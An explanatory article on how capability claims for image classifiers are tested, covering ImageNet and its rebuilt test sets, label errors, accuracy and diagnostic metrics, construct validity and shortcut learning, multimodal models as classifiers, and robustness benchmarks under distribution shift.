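# How claims about what image classifiers can recognise are tested

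## Image classifiers and the claims made for them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "tabby cat", "pneumonia" or "faked photograph". Developers usually say that their program can recognise cats or detect pneumonia, and often that it can do so as well as a person. The evidence is usually the percentage of correct answers the program gave on a collection of labelled images. Researchers in computer vision, medicine and statistics have devised further tests of how well that percentage supports the claim.

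### From pixels to a label

A digital colour photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, which give the brightness of red, green and blue. A picture 224 pixels on a side, a common input size, comes to 150,528 numbers. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic steps whose results depend on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The chain reduces the picture to a much shorter list of numbers, its features. In the standard design a last step then multiplies the features by a separate set of weights for each possible label and adds up the results, which yields one score per label. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

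p(k) = exp(s(k)) / Σ exp(s(j))

Here s(k) is the score for label k, and the sum runs over all labels j. The program returns the label with the largest p. The formula does not guarantee that answers with p = 0.9 are right nine times in ten, although people often read p as the program's confidence.

Developers set a network's weights by training it on labelled images. They run each image through the network and compute a penalty, usually −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The penalty is close to zero when p is close to 1, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0. Gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and the cycle repeats over the whole collection many times. Nobody specifies what a cat looks like. Using any pattern in the pixels that helps to predict the label lowers the penalty, whether or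 not a person would count that pattern as part of the cat.

A low penalty on the training images doesn't show that a network can classify new ones, since a lookup table that stored every training image with its label would also achieve it. A network has overfitted if it has learned peculiarities of its training images and fails on new ones. The usual safeguard, as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, is to split the available images at random, train the network on one part and score it on the other, the test set. This detects memorisation, but both parts come from the same source, with the same cameras, photographers' habits and labelling rules, so a good score shows only that the network can classify new images similar to those it was trained on.

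### ImageNet

The best-known test of this sort is ImageNet. The full collection holds more than 14 million images, but the name usually refers to the subset used in an annual competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built this subset. They chose 1,000 categories from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, so that no category contains another. Many of the distinctions are fine. Since 2012, for example, the list has included 120 breeds of dog. The organisers gathered candidate pictures from Flickr and other search engines, with queries in several languages, and paid online workers to vote on whether each picture contained the intended object.

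The version of ImageNet in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers keep the test labels secret, so researchers commonly use the validation images as their test set. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026), for example, set aside 50,000 training images for tuning and reported results on the official validation images. "ImageNet accuracy" is therefore usually measured on the 50,000 public validation images. Each has exactly one label, even when the photograph shows objects from several classes.

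### Three kinds of classifier

The oldest image classifier design still in use is a network with a fixed list of labels. It can return only the labels it was trained on, and adding a new one requires collecting labelled examples and training the network again.

Image-text models loosen that restriction. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) presents CLIP, the OpenAI model that made them popular. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and both turn their input into a list of numbers of the same length. OpenAI trained the pair on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Training moved the two lists closer together when the image and text belonged together and further apart when they did not. To classify a picture, the user writes each candidate label into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}."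 and picks the sentence whose numbers are closest to the picture's.

CLIP reached 76.2% on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network with a fixed list of labels. CLIP's score depends on the sentences used to present the labels as well as on the model. ImageNet includes both construction cranes and the birds, for example, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them. Putting each label into a sentence template added 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 different templates added another 3.5.

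Multimodal models are language models that also accept images and answer questions about them. They reply in free text, so the tester has to decide how to ask the question and how to mark the answer. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared the common ways of doing this and found that they give very different results. They showed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 625 ImageNet pictures, each from a different class. When the model had to choose between the right label and three wrong ones picked at random, it was correct 99.6% of the time. This fell to 90.7% when the wrong labels were ones that another classifier tends to confuse with the right one, and to 74.7% when the prompt listed all 1,000 class names.

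The tester can also ask an open question ("What type of object is in this image?"), which is closer to how people use these models but makes the replies much harder to mark. "Sofa" is a correct answer when the label is "couch", and "dog" is true of a pug but vague. Conti, Mancini and colleagues, in *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, tested 13 models on ten datasets and marked the same replies in several ways. On two datasets of common objects and places, one model (Qwen2VL 7B) scored 46.4% when the reply had to contain the exact words of the label and 78.7% when a second language model judged whether the reply fitted. Neither figure can be taken as the true score, because requiring the exact words rejects good answers and the judging model makes mistakes.

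Kisel and colleagues also tested all three designs on the same 31,250 ImageNet pictures. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's own labels, scored 90.1%. SigLIP 2, a later model of the CLIP type, scored 84.1%, and GPT-4o, with the full list of names in its prompt, scored 76.4%. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025) found that several multimodal models performed well below specialist programs on every standard vision task it covered. Both comparisons used multimodal models that their makers have since replaced, so the size of the gaps applies only to those versions.

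### Measures of accuracy

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the program's highest-scoring label is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among the five highest-scoring, so it is always at least as high as top-1. CLIP, for example, has a top-1 accuracy of 76.2% and a top-5 accuracy of 95%. "Accuracy" alone usually means top-1.

Many practical tasks have only two answers, such as disease or no disease. A single accuracy figure can mislead here, because a program that never reports a rare disease is nearly always right. Researchers therefore report both sensitivity, the share of positive cases (images that do show the disease) that the program labels positive, and specificity, the share of negative cases that it labels negative. Both depend on a threshold. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2021) explains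 that the network produces a continuous score, and someone has to choose the value above which the score counts as positive. A lower threshold finds more of the positive cases but also produces more false alarms.

AUC, or "area under the curve", summarises a classifier's performance over all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

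None of these measures gives the quantity that matters most to someone who has just received a positive result, which is the share of positive calls that are correct. Statisticians call it the positive predictive value. It depends on prevalence, the proportion of positive cases among all the images the program meets:

share of positive calls that are correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

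Precision is the share of alarms that are true, so it falls as prevalence falls and false alarms make up more of the total. AUC does not reflect this drop. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing measures for image analysis, includes a case with an AUC of 0.95 but an average precision of only 0.32 (average precision summarises precision over all thresholds). Sensitivity and specificity are also usually treated as independent of prevalence, but *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes that the choice of patients in a study can shift them in practice.

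Readers of test results easily confuse these quantities, and professional training helps only to a limited extent. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave eight problems to 30 physicians and 56 students. Each problem stated the sensitivity and specificity of a test and the prevalence of the illness, and participants had to judge how likely a patient with a positive result was to be ill. Depending on the problem, 65% to 93% of the answers were wrong. The physicians did not do significantly better than the students on a score that combined correctness with confidence.

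Each of these figures is an estimate from a finite number of images, and a confidence interval expresses the resulting uncertainty. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would enclose the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For an accuracy p on n independent images, it is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). An accuracy near 76% on 50,000 images therefore has a margin of about 0.4 percentage points, while GPT-4o's 74.7% on 625 images has a margin of about 3.4. Kisel and colleagues print a margin of only 0.2 points for the GPT-4o result because theirs measures the variation between repeated runs on the same images and leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of images.

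### The parts of a capability claim

A capability claim is a claim that a classifier can recognise some kind of thing, in some range of images, at some rate of error. Many claims add a comparison. In "Our model recognises cows as well as a farmer does", for example, most of the claim is implicit.

A claim about an image classifier has to specify what the model recognises. A cow, for example, can be brown or white, standing or lying down, or half hidden by a gate. The claim also has to specify the range of images, which might be any photograph or only daylight pictures from a camera above a particular field. It needs a measure of error and the conditions under which the error was measured, since GPT-4o scored both 99.6% and 74.7% on the same pictures under different conditions. A yes-or-no task needs at least two error figures, because missing a cow has different consequences from reporting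 one that isn't there.

The comparison with human performance is often the weakest part of a claim about an image classifier. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the "human performance" against which developers have measured ImageNet classifiers consists of a single graduate student's annotations. A person with good eyesight may do badly at choosing among 120 dog breeds because they don't know the breeds' names. Matching one student's results is therefore little evidence that a classifier can match farmers or radiologists.

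### Shortcuts and construct validity

A test score can be accurate while the claim based on it is false. In an invented example, a company collects photographs from farms, splits them at random into training and test sets, and trains a network to decide whether a picture contains a cow. The test set has 500 pictures with a cow and 500 without. Grass appears in the background of 475 of the cow pictures but only 25 of the others. The network has learned to return "cow" whenever a picture contains enough grass, so it classifies 475 pictures in each group correctly. Its sensitivity, specificity and accuracy are all 95%, with a confidence interval for accuracy of about 93.6% to 96.4%.

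The company's 95% figure correctly describes how often the network's labels match on farm photographs, and another thousand photographs from the same farms would give much the same result. But the claim that the network "recognises cows" is false, because it will miss a cow on a beach and find one on an empty football pitch. A larger test set of farm photographs would only narrow the interval around the network's accuracy on farm photographs, which is not enough to support the claim.

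Grass here is a shortcut: a feature that predicts the label in the available data but is not what the model is claimed to recognise. Geirhos and colleagues report that real networks fail to recognise cows away from grassland. To demonstrate the mechanism, they trained a simple network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) each predicted the label in the original data, so scores on similar test images could not show which one the network used.

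Whether a shortcut matters depends on the claim. If the company had promised only to sort pictures from these farms, the grass rule might work well enough for years. Going from "95% on this test" to "recognises cows" requires construct validity, which means that the test measures what its users say it measures. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines construct validity for machine learning as "how well an experimental setting relates to a research claim". On this view, the same test can be valid for a narrow claim but not for a broad one, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) accordingly places the limits of benchmarks in the inferences people draw from scores.

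Psychologists check a new test against older, trusted ones. Its results should agree closely with those of tests for the same ability and less closely with those of tests for other abilities. This method is hard to apply to AI because few if any benchmarks have been checked this way themselves. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied an adapted version to 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for supposedly different abilities ranked models about as similarly as benchmarks for the same ability did. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found weaknesses related to validity in nearly every paper. Its count does not carry over to image tests, but they have the same gap between what a score shows and what people claim from it.

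No single test settles construct validity. Researchers instead collect several kinds of evidence, each of which answers a narrower question:

- New test images and corrected labels: does the score survive when someone rebuilds the test?
- Images from other places, cameras or hospitals: does the ability extend beyond the source of the training data?
- Controlled changes to one visual cue: which features does the label depend on?
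- Removal of the relevant evidence: does the score stay high when there is nothing left to recognise?
- Worst-case search and mathematical proof: how small a change to a picture can produce a wrong label, and can anyone rule such changes out?
- Repetition by independent teams: do other people get the same result, with the same data or with new data?
- Audits of products: does the version on sale perform as its maker states?

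## Repeating the benchmark with new images and corrected labels

The simplest way to check a test score is to build the test set again. A new team collects images from the same source, labels them using the same instructions, and runs the existing models on them. None of the models' developers has seen these images. If the published accuracy was sound, the new accuracy should match it to within sampling error.

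A test set gives a fair estimate of a model's accuracy only if nobody used it to choose that model, and developers have relied on the same few test sets for years. A team tries many settings and publishes the one that scores highest, and the next team builds on the result. Nobody trains on the test images, but some of the accumulated gain could be luck with those particular images and might not carry over to new ones. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting, and the conventional view was that heavily reused benchmarks must suffer from it.

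### Two rebuilt test sets

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) began with CIFAR-10, a small benchmark of 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Its makers took the pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million filed under some 75,000 search words, and left many suitable ones unused. The team traced every CIFAR-10 picture back to its search word and collected new pictures under the same words in the same proportions. The most common search word in the airplane class, for example, was "stealth bomber", so a new set full of airliners would have been a different test. One author played the role of the original student labellers and picked about 9,000 candidates, and a second author removed the unclear ones. The finished set, CIFAR-10.1, has about 2,000 pictures, and the team did not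 run a classifier on any of them until the set was complete.

A year later, the same team rebuilt the ImageNet validation set with new images in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). They gathered candidate pictures uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same period as the originals. They showed paid online workers grids of 48 pictures with the definition of a class, and asked them to select every picture that contained the object. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The team included some original validation images in the grids to estimate their selection frequencies too. They then drew ten new pictures per class with the same spread of selection frequencies as the originals. The resulting 10,000 images form ImageNet-V2.

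Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet-V2. The accuracy of the best ImageNet model tested fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 images, sampling error is at most about one point, so chance cannot explain drops this large.

### The straight line between old and new scores

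The old scores nevertheless predicted the new ones very well. Plotted against each other, they lay close to a straight line (accuracies in per cent):

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

Under the ImageNet formula, a model that scores 70% on the old images should score about 57.5% on the new ones, and a model that scores 80% should score about 68.6%. A ten-point gain on the old images therefore corresponds to a gain of about eleven points on the new ones. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

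Adaptive overfitting does not easily explain this pattern. Later models were developed after more tuning on the same images, so more of their score should come from luck, and they should lose more accuracy on new images. The line would then have a slope below 1. Recht and colleagues found slopes above 1, with the more accurate models losing least. They concede that the slope would not reveal overfitting if reusing the images had caused the same drop in percentage points for every model, old or recent.

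They also give a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose each picture has a difficulty, normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each classifier has a skill s. Let the chance of a right answer be Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The classifier's accuracy on the whole test set is then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

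Applying the inverse of Φ to the accuracy leaves an expression that is linear in s. Scores on two test sets with different μ and σ therefore fall on a straight line once both go through that transformation, which also fitted the real ImageNet scores better than the raw percentages did. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration only, but it shows that a line is what one would expect if the new pictures were simply harder. (Later work measures a model's "effective robustness" by how far it sits above such a line.)

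Several other explanations failed. About 8% of the original CIFAR-10 test images were near-duplicates of other CIFAR-10 images, and most models classified almost all of these correctly, but removing them would lower a typical score by less than one point. Retuning a network's settings raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 from 85.3% to 85.8% at best. A network trained to tell old test images from new ones was right 53.1% of the time, barely better than chance. Nine graduate students labelled the images that the networks found hardest, and on average they scored 0.8 points higher on the new images than on the old ones. That comparison used only 115 new images, so it can rule out only a large difference in human accuracy.

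In the most informative experiment, Recht and colleagues built two more versions of ImageNet-V2 from the same pool of Flickr candidates, using pictures that more of the workers had selected. All three versions had passed a manual check for wrong labels.

| How the team chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original validation set | 73% | −11.8 points |
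| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

A seemingly minor decision about votes changed accuracy by 14 points, about as much as accuracy varies among the convolutional networks that followed AlexNet. The size of the reported drop therefore depends on whether the team matched the votes correctly.

### How noisy votes let in harder pictures

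*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) argues that the new pictures were harder than the originals they were matched to, and that this error was almost impossible to see in the available data. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of how often people in general would select a picture. ImageNet's makers had already discarded most unclear pictures, so a validation image with seven votes out of ten is probably a clear picture that happened to get fewer votes than it usually would. A raw Flickr candidate with seven votes is more likely an unclear picture that happened to get more. Pairing the two therefore puts a harder picture in the new set.

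An invented example with a simpler rule shows how large the effect can be. Ten annotators vote on each image, and the team keeps those with eight or more votes. Easy images attract each vote with probability 0.9 and hard ones with probability 0.6. An easy image then has a 93% chance of getting through and a hard one a 16.7% chance. If the pool holds equal numbers of both, hard images make up

0.167 / (0.167 + 0.930) = 15%

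of those the team keeps. If the pool is 80% hard, the share is

(0.8 × 0.167) / (0.8 × 0.167 + 0.2 × 0.930) = 42%

A classifier that gets 90% of the easy images and half of the hard ones right would score 84% on the set from the even pool and 73% on the set from the harder pool. The votes would barely show the difference between the sets, since the average image in both would win about nine of its ten. Only a fresh panel would reveal it, by selecting 85% of the images in the first set and 77% of those in the second.

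More annotators reduce the problem but never remove it. Engstrom and colleagues consider a case where selection frequencies in the raw pool follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Frequencies in the original test set follow a similar curve shifted upwards. With n votes per image, a share n / (n + α + β) of the rebuilt set resembles the original test set, and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool. For α = β = 2 and ten votes, the share resembling the unfiltered pool is 4/14, or 29%.

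To measure the real effect, Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes from 40 workers per image. These workers selected the original ImageNet images 85.2% of the time and the ImageNet-V2 images 80.7% of the time. In the votes that Recht and colleagues had used, the ImageNet-V2 images were selected slightly more often, at 73% against 71%. Engstrom and colleagues then reweighted the images by the new votes to estimate how the models would have scored if the two sets had matched. This cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Even 40 votes per image are noisy, and two methods of correcting for that noise lowered the estimate further, to 4.6 points and to 3.6 points with a margin of error of 1.5.

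The new votes came from better-paid and more carefully screened workers, which could have changed more than the noise. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues rebuilt the test set from the original votes, using five per image instead of Recht and colleagues' ten. The drop grew from 12 points to 14, as their account predicts. The remaining 3.6 points may still contain some selection bias, because the correction does not account for some workers selecting pictures more readily than others.

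After the correction, most of the drop on ImageNet-V2 comes from harder pictures, and much less from a failure on pictures comparable to the old ones. The case against adaptive overfitting also becomes slightly weaker. The corrected slope of 1.01 ± 0.09 no longer shows that recent models lose less than old ones, but it still gives no sign that their progress disappears on new images.

*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the same drop to pictures that show objects from several classes. ImageNet-V2 has more of these pictures, and the test accepts only one answer for each. The two explanations probably overlap, because a picture crowded with objects may also get fewer votes, so their contributions cannot simply be added.

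### Wrong and missing labels

The weakness comes from how ImageNet was labelled. Workers voted on a label that usually came from the search query that had found the picture, and a yes vote did not mean that the labelled object was the main or only one. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), workers instead chose a label for each distinct object from a short list of candidates.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels for the validation images and counted an answer as correct if it matched any valid label. They found that progress on the original labels still went with progress on the new ones, but less closely than before. They also scored the original labels against the new ones, as if the original labels were a classifier's answers, and found that recent models scored higher. At that level of accuracy, a model can be marked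 wrong on the original test for a correct answer.

In the most thorough relabelling so far, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), a group in Prague trained seven annotators to go through all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and draw a box around every object from the 1,000 classes that a viewer would notice at once. The group judges about 12% of the original labels to be wrong. In 5.5% of the images the only valid label is a different one, in 2.8% there are several valid labels but not the original, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the classes. One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, an almost identical American snake, which the group confirmed by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

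Another finding, that a third of the images have more than one valid label, is less certain. Four earlier projects put the share between 11% and 22%. The result depends on how closely annotators look. Volkov and colleagues had to change their rule partway through, after finding that annotators were labelling objects a few dozen pixels wide that they could identify only from the surroundings.

The corrections raise some classifiers' scores far more than others'. In an earlier project that covered 625 of the classes, Kisel and colleagues saw PaliGemma 2, a multimodal model, rise from 37.1% to 47.9% and GPT-4o rise from 76.4% to 82.4%. EVA-02, which had learned from ImageNet's own training labels, stayed at about 90%, so its lead over GPT-4o shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7. EVA-02 lost about as many points from the corrections as it gained, and its answers were correct under both sets of labels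 for only 84.4% of the images. A network trained on ImageNet learns the dataset's labelling habits as well as its objects, and both raise its score when it is tested against the original labels.

Part of the multimodal models' gain comes from the scoring, because Kisel and colleagues accepted any answer for the 4.3% of images that had no valid label. Volkov and colleagues left such images out, and three newer multimodal models still gained 5 to 6 points, with GPT-5.4 rising from 72.5% to 77.6%. The corrected labels may also lean towards multimodal models, because annotators could see suggestions from other models, without names attached, and in a later round of checking these came from multimodal models. The suggestions did help annotators, who adopted or added GPT-4o's answer about half the time when they reviewed difficult images on which it had disagreed with them.

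Wrong labels probably also explain some of the ImageNet-V2 drop. Volkov and colleagues looked at images on which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, gave the same answer. That answer differed from the corrected label 4.7% of the time on ImageNet, and from the official label 11.2% of the time on ImageNet-V2. They treat the excess as label errors and estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 ImageNet-V2 images are mislabelled. This assumes that the two models make the same mistake equally often on both sets. They may well share more mistakes on ImageNet-V2 because its pictures are harder, so the true number of mislabelled images could be below 436.

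### How accurate people are on ImageNet

Labels matter just as much for the claim that a classifier has overtaken people. The usual human benchmark comes from Russakovsky and colleagues, who had two trained annotators take the test under the competition's rule of five guesses per image. One annotator was wrong on 5.1% of 1,500 images, compared with about 6.8% for GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014. The other was wrong on 12.0% of 258 images, compared with about 5.8% for GoogLeNet. Russakovsky and colleagues concluded that people need a lot of practice with the 1,000 classes before they can compete.

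The annotator and GoogLeNet also mostly failed on different images. Of the 1,500 images, both failed on 30, the annotator alone failed on about 46, and the network alone failed on about 72. Because similar error totals can come from different abilities, some researchers measure "error consistency", the degree to which people and networks fail on the same images.

Shankar and colleagues (2020) made a fairer comparison between people and models. According to *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), they relabelled 20,000 of the validation images and found more than one valid label on roughly a fifth of them. They then tested people on 1,000 of these images, and a panel of five experts reviewed the answers of both the people and the models. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) reports that they recommend dropping the problematic images, accepting any answer that the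 labellers marked as correct or unclear, and averaging the accuracies for each class. Someone who answers "desk" for a photograph of a desk with a computer mouse on it is then not marked wrong just because the official label is "computer mouse".

### The effect of the question

In some published comparisons, multimodal models had performed far worse than specialist classifiers, while in others they had matched CLIP-type models. Kisel and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to how the testers collected and scored the models' answers.

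One cause is how studies treat answers that are not on the list. When the prompt contained all 1,000 class names, GPT-4o gave a name that was not among them for 5.3% of the pictures, and LLaVA-OneVision, an openly available model, did so for 26.8%. Earlier studies marked such answers wrong. Kisel and colleagues used a text network like CLIP's to replace each one with the class name closest to it in meaning. They also tried an open question with no list and matched the replies to class names in the same way. The table gives each model's accuracy on the original labels for the same 31,250 pictures.

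| Model | List of names, stray answers wrong | List of names, stray answers matched | Open question, replies matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% |

LLaVA-OneVision gained almost 19 points with no change to the model, the pictures or the labels. A study that used only the strictest marking would have seriously understated what the model can recognise. No single procedure suited every model, since GPT-4o and InternVL3.5 did best with the list and the other two did best without it.

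Multiple-choice questions instead overstate what a model can recognise, as GPT-4o's 99.6% with random wrong options suggests. An earlier study reported that more plausible wrong options lowered scores only slightly, but Kisel and colleagues measured a fall of 10 to 15 points with newer models. They also found that accuracy shifted substantially with the number and order of pictures in a single request, though neither affects what a picture shows.

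## Testing on images from other sources and conditions

Recht and colleagues tried to make their new pictures as similar to the originals as possible. Other researchers change the weather, the medium, the camera or the place, keep the labels, and measure how far accuracy falls. A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is later given. These tests matter for capability claims because few people who hear that a program recognises lighthouses would expect it to fail in fog.

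### Artificially damaged pictures

The easiest way to build a shifted test set is to damage an existing one. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of damage to the ImageNet validation images. Some imitate camera faults, such as low-light noise or poor focus, while others imitate snow, frost and fog, or digital processing such as pixelation. Each kind is applied at five strengths, so the benchmark, ImageNet-C, contains 75 damaged versions of the validation set. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the same kinds of damage, since earlier work had found that networks trained on one type of blur did not perform better on other types.

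Fog usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates for different corruptions are hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide each model's errors by those of a baseline, AlexNet. If E(s, c) is the top-1 error rate on corruption c at strength s, the corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, about 23% lower than AlexNet. On undamaged images, its error rate was 45% lower than AlexNet's (23.9% against 43.5%), so the improvement carried over only partly to damaged images.

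A second formula, relative corruption error, subtracts each model's error on clean images before dividing. If fog raises a classifier's error rate from 20% to 50% and AlexNet's from 44% to 74% (invented figures, averaged over the five strengths), the classifier's corruption error is 50/74, or 68%, but its relative corruption error is 30/30, or 100%. Fog adds 30 percentage points to both error rates, so the classifier makes fewer mistakes in fog only because it makes fewer on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich found no improvement by this measure between AlexNet and the ResNets, and perhaps a slight decline.

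ImageNet-C scores from different papers may not match exactly because researchers have used slightly different procedures, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes. Another question is whether artificial damage resembles real damage. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that results on artificial blur tracked results on real blur. This supports ImageNet-C as a test of blur, but is little evidence of how classifiers will perform on images from a different country or hospital.

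### Drawings, toys and unusual viewpoints

ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, origami figures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks and colleagues collected these kinds of image because ImageNet's annotators had been told to accept only photographs. They used Flickr searches such as "lighthouse cartoon", then paid workers picked out the correct images and graduate students checked them again. The team left out many classes that are hard to tell apart, since even a careful annotator would struggle to distinguish a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier.

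ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of the ordinary ImageNet pictures in these classes and 63.9% of the renditions. Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled images reduced the error on renditions only to 62.8%. Distorting the training images in varied ways reduced it to 53.2%. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a similar test with sketch-like images that match the ImageNet validation set in categories and scale.

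A drawing differs from a photograph in many ways, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show which difference caused it. Hendrycks and colleagues also built a test that changes one thing at a time. They trained classifiers to identify 20 types of business from Google StreetView pictures of shopfronts, all taken in North America in 2019 with a new camera system. The error rate changed little on pictures from earlier years or an older camera, but it roughly doubled on pictures from France, and none of the training methods the researchers tried helped much.

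In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues controlled for background, rotation and viewpoint by having objects photographed with each of these chosen at random, so that a model could not rely on, say, chairs usually standing upright in a dining room. The set has roughly 50,000 pictures in 313 classes, about 113 of which overlap with ImageNet, according to Codesota's *ObjectNet* page. The paper's abstract reports that recognition systems performed 40–45% worse on it than on other benchmarks.

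These first results describe networks designed between 2012 and 2019, and they are a poor guide to how well current models recognise sketches or upturned chairs.

### Camera traps, hospitals and satellites

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets, six of them of images, in which the test data differ from the training data in ways that real users face. One contains 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that ecologists leave in the wild, and the task is to name the species from a list of 182. Another contains small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to spot tumours. In both, the test images come from cameras or hospitals that are not represented in the training set.

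| Task | Measure | Familiar source | New source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species in camera-trap photographs | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Tumours in tissue patches | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |

(Macro F1 combines precision and sensitivity for each species, then averages over species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one.)

Part of such a gap could arise because the new images are harder for any model, as happened with ImageNet-V2. The tumour comparison doesn't control for this, because its two scores come from patches at different hospitals. Koh and colleagues did control for it, using satellite images of buildings and land use. A model trained on images from before 2013 correctly classified 32.3% of images from 2016 onwards in the region where its accuracy was lowest. When the training set also included some of the later images, the figure was 48.6%. Both models were tested on images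 from the later period, so harder images cannot explain the difference.

Koh and colleagues chose only datasets with large drops in performance for WILDS. They rejected others, including one on recognising objects from self-driving cars in different places, where changing location had little effect on performance. A WILDS result is therefore good evidence that a classifier can fail in a new hospital, but it can't be used to estimate how often a change of source causes such failures.

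### Effective robustness

Models that do well on ImageNet usually do well on shifted images too. A high score on shifted images may therefore reflect nothing more than good ordinary accuracy. In 2020 Taori and colleagues proposed a measure that separates the two:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − accuracy predicted from the standard score

The prediction comes from a line fitted to ordinary models, usually ones trained on ImageNet. In the invented example below, three ordinary models lie exactly on the line: shifted = 1.2 × standard − 44.

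| Model (invented) | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model A | 60% | 28% | 28% | 0 |
| Ordinary model B | 70% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Ordinary model C | 80% | 52% | 52% | 0 |
| New model D | 75% | 60% | 46% | +14 points |
| New model E | 90% | 65% | 64% | +1 point |

Model D loses much less accuracy than expected from its standard score. Model E has almost no effective robustness, but it is still the better choice for someone who needs to classify the shifted images because it gets more of them right. Taori and colleagues therefore also looked at relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted images when developers modify a model. If D is a modified version of C, its relative robustness is +8 points.

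A straight line through raw percentages can predict impossible values, such as the −2% that the line above gives for a model with a standard accuracy of 35%. Radford and colleagues therefore describe the relation as linear after converting each accuracy p to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.

### The dispute over CLIP

Radford and colleagues used effective robustness to argue that CLIP is unusually robust. They tested CLIP models "zero-shot", with no training on ImageNet's labelled pictures, on seven sets of naturally shifted images. Every CLIP model had much higher effective robustness than the ordinary ImageNet models, and CLIP reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy by up to 75%.

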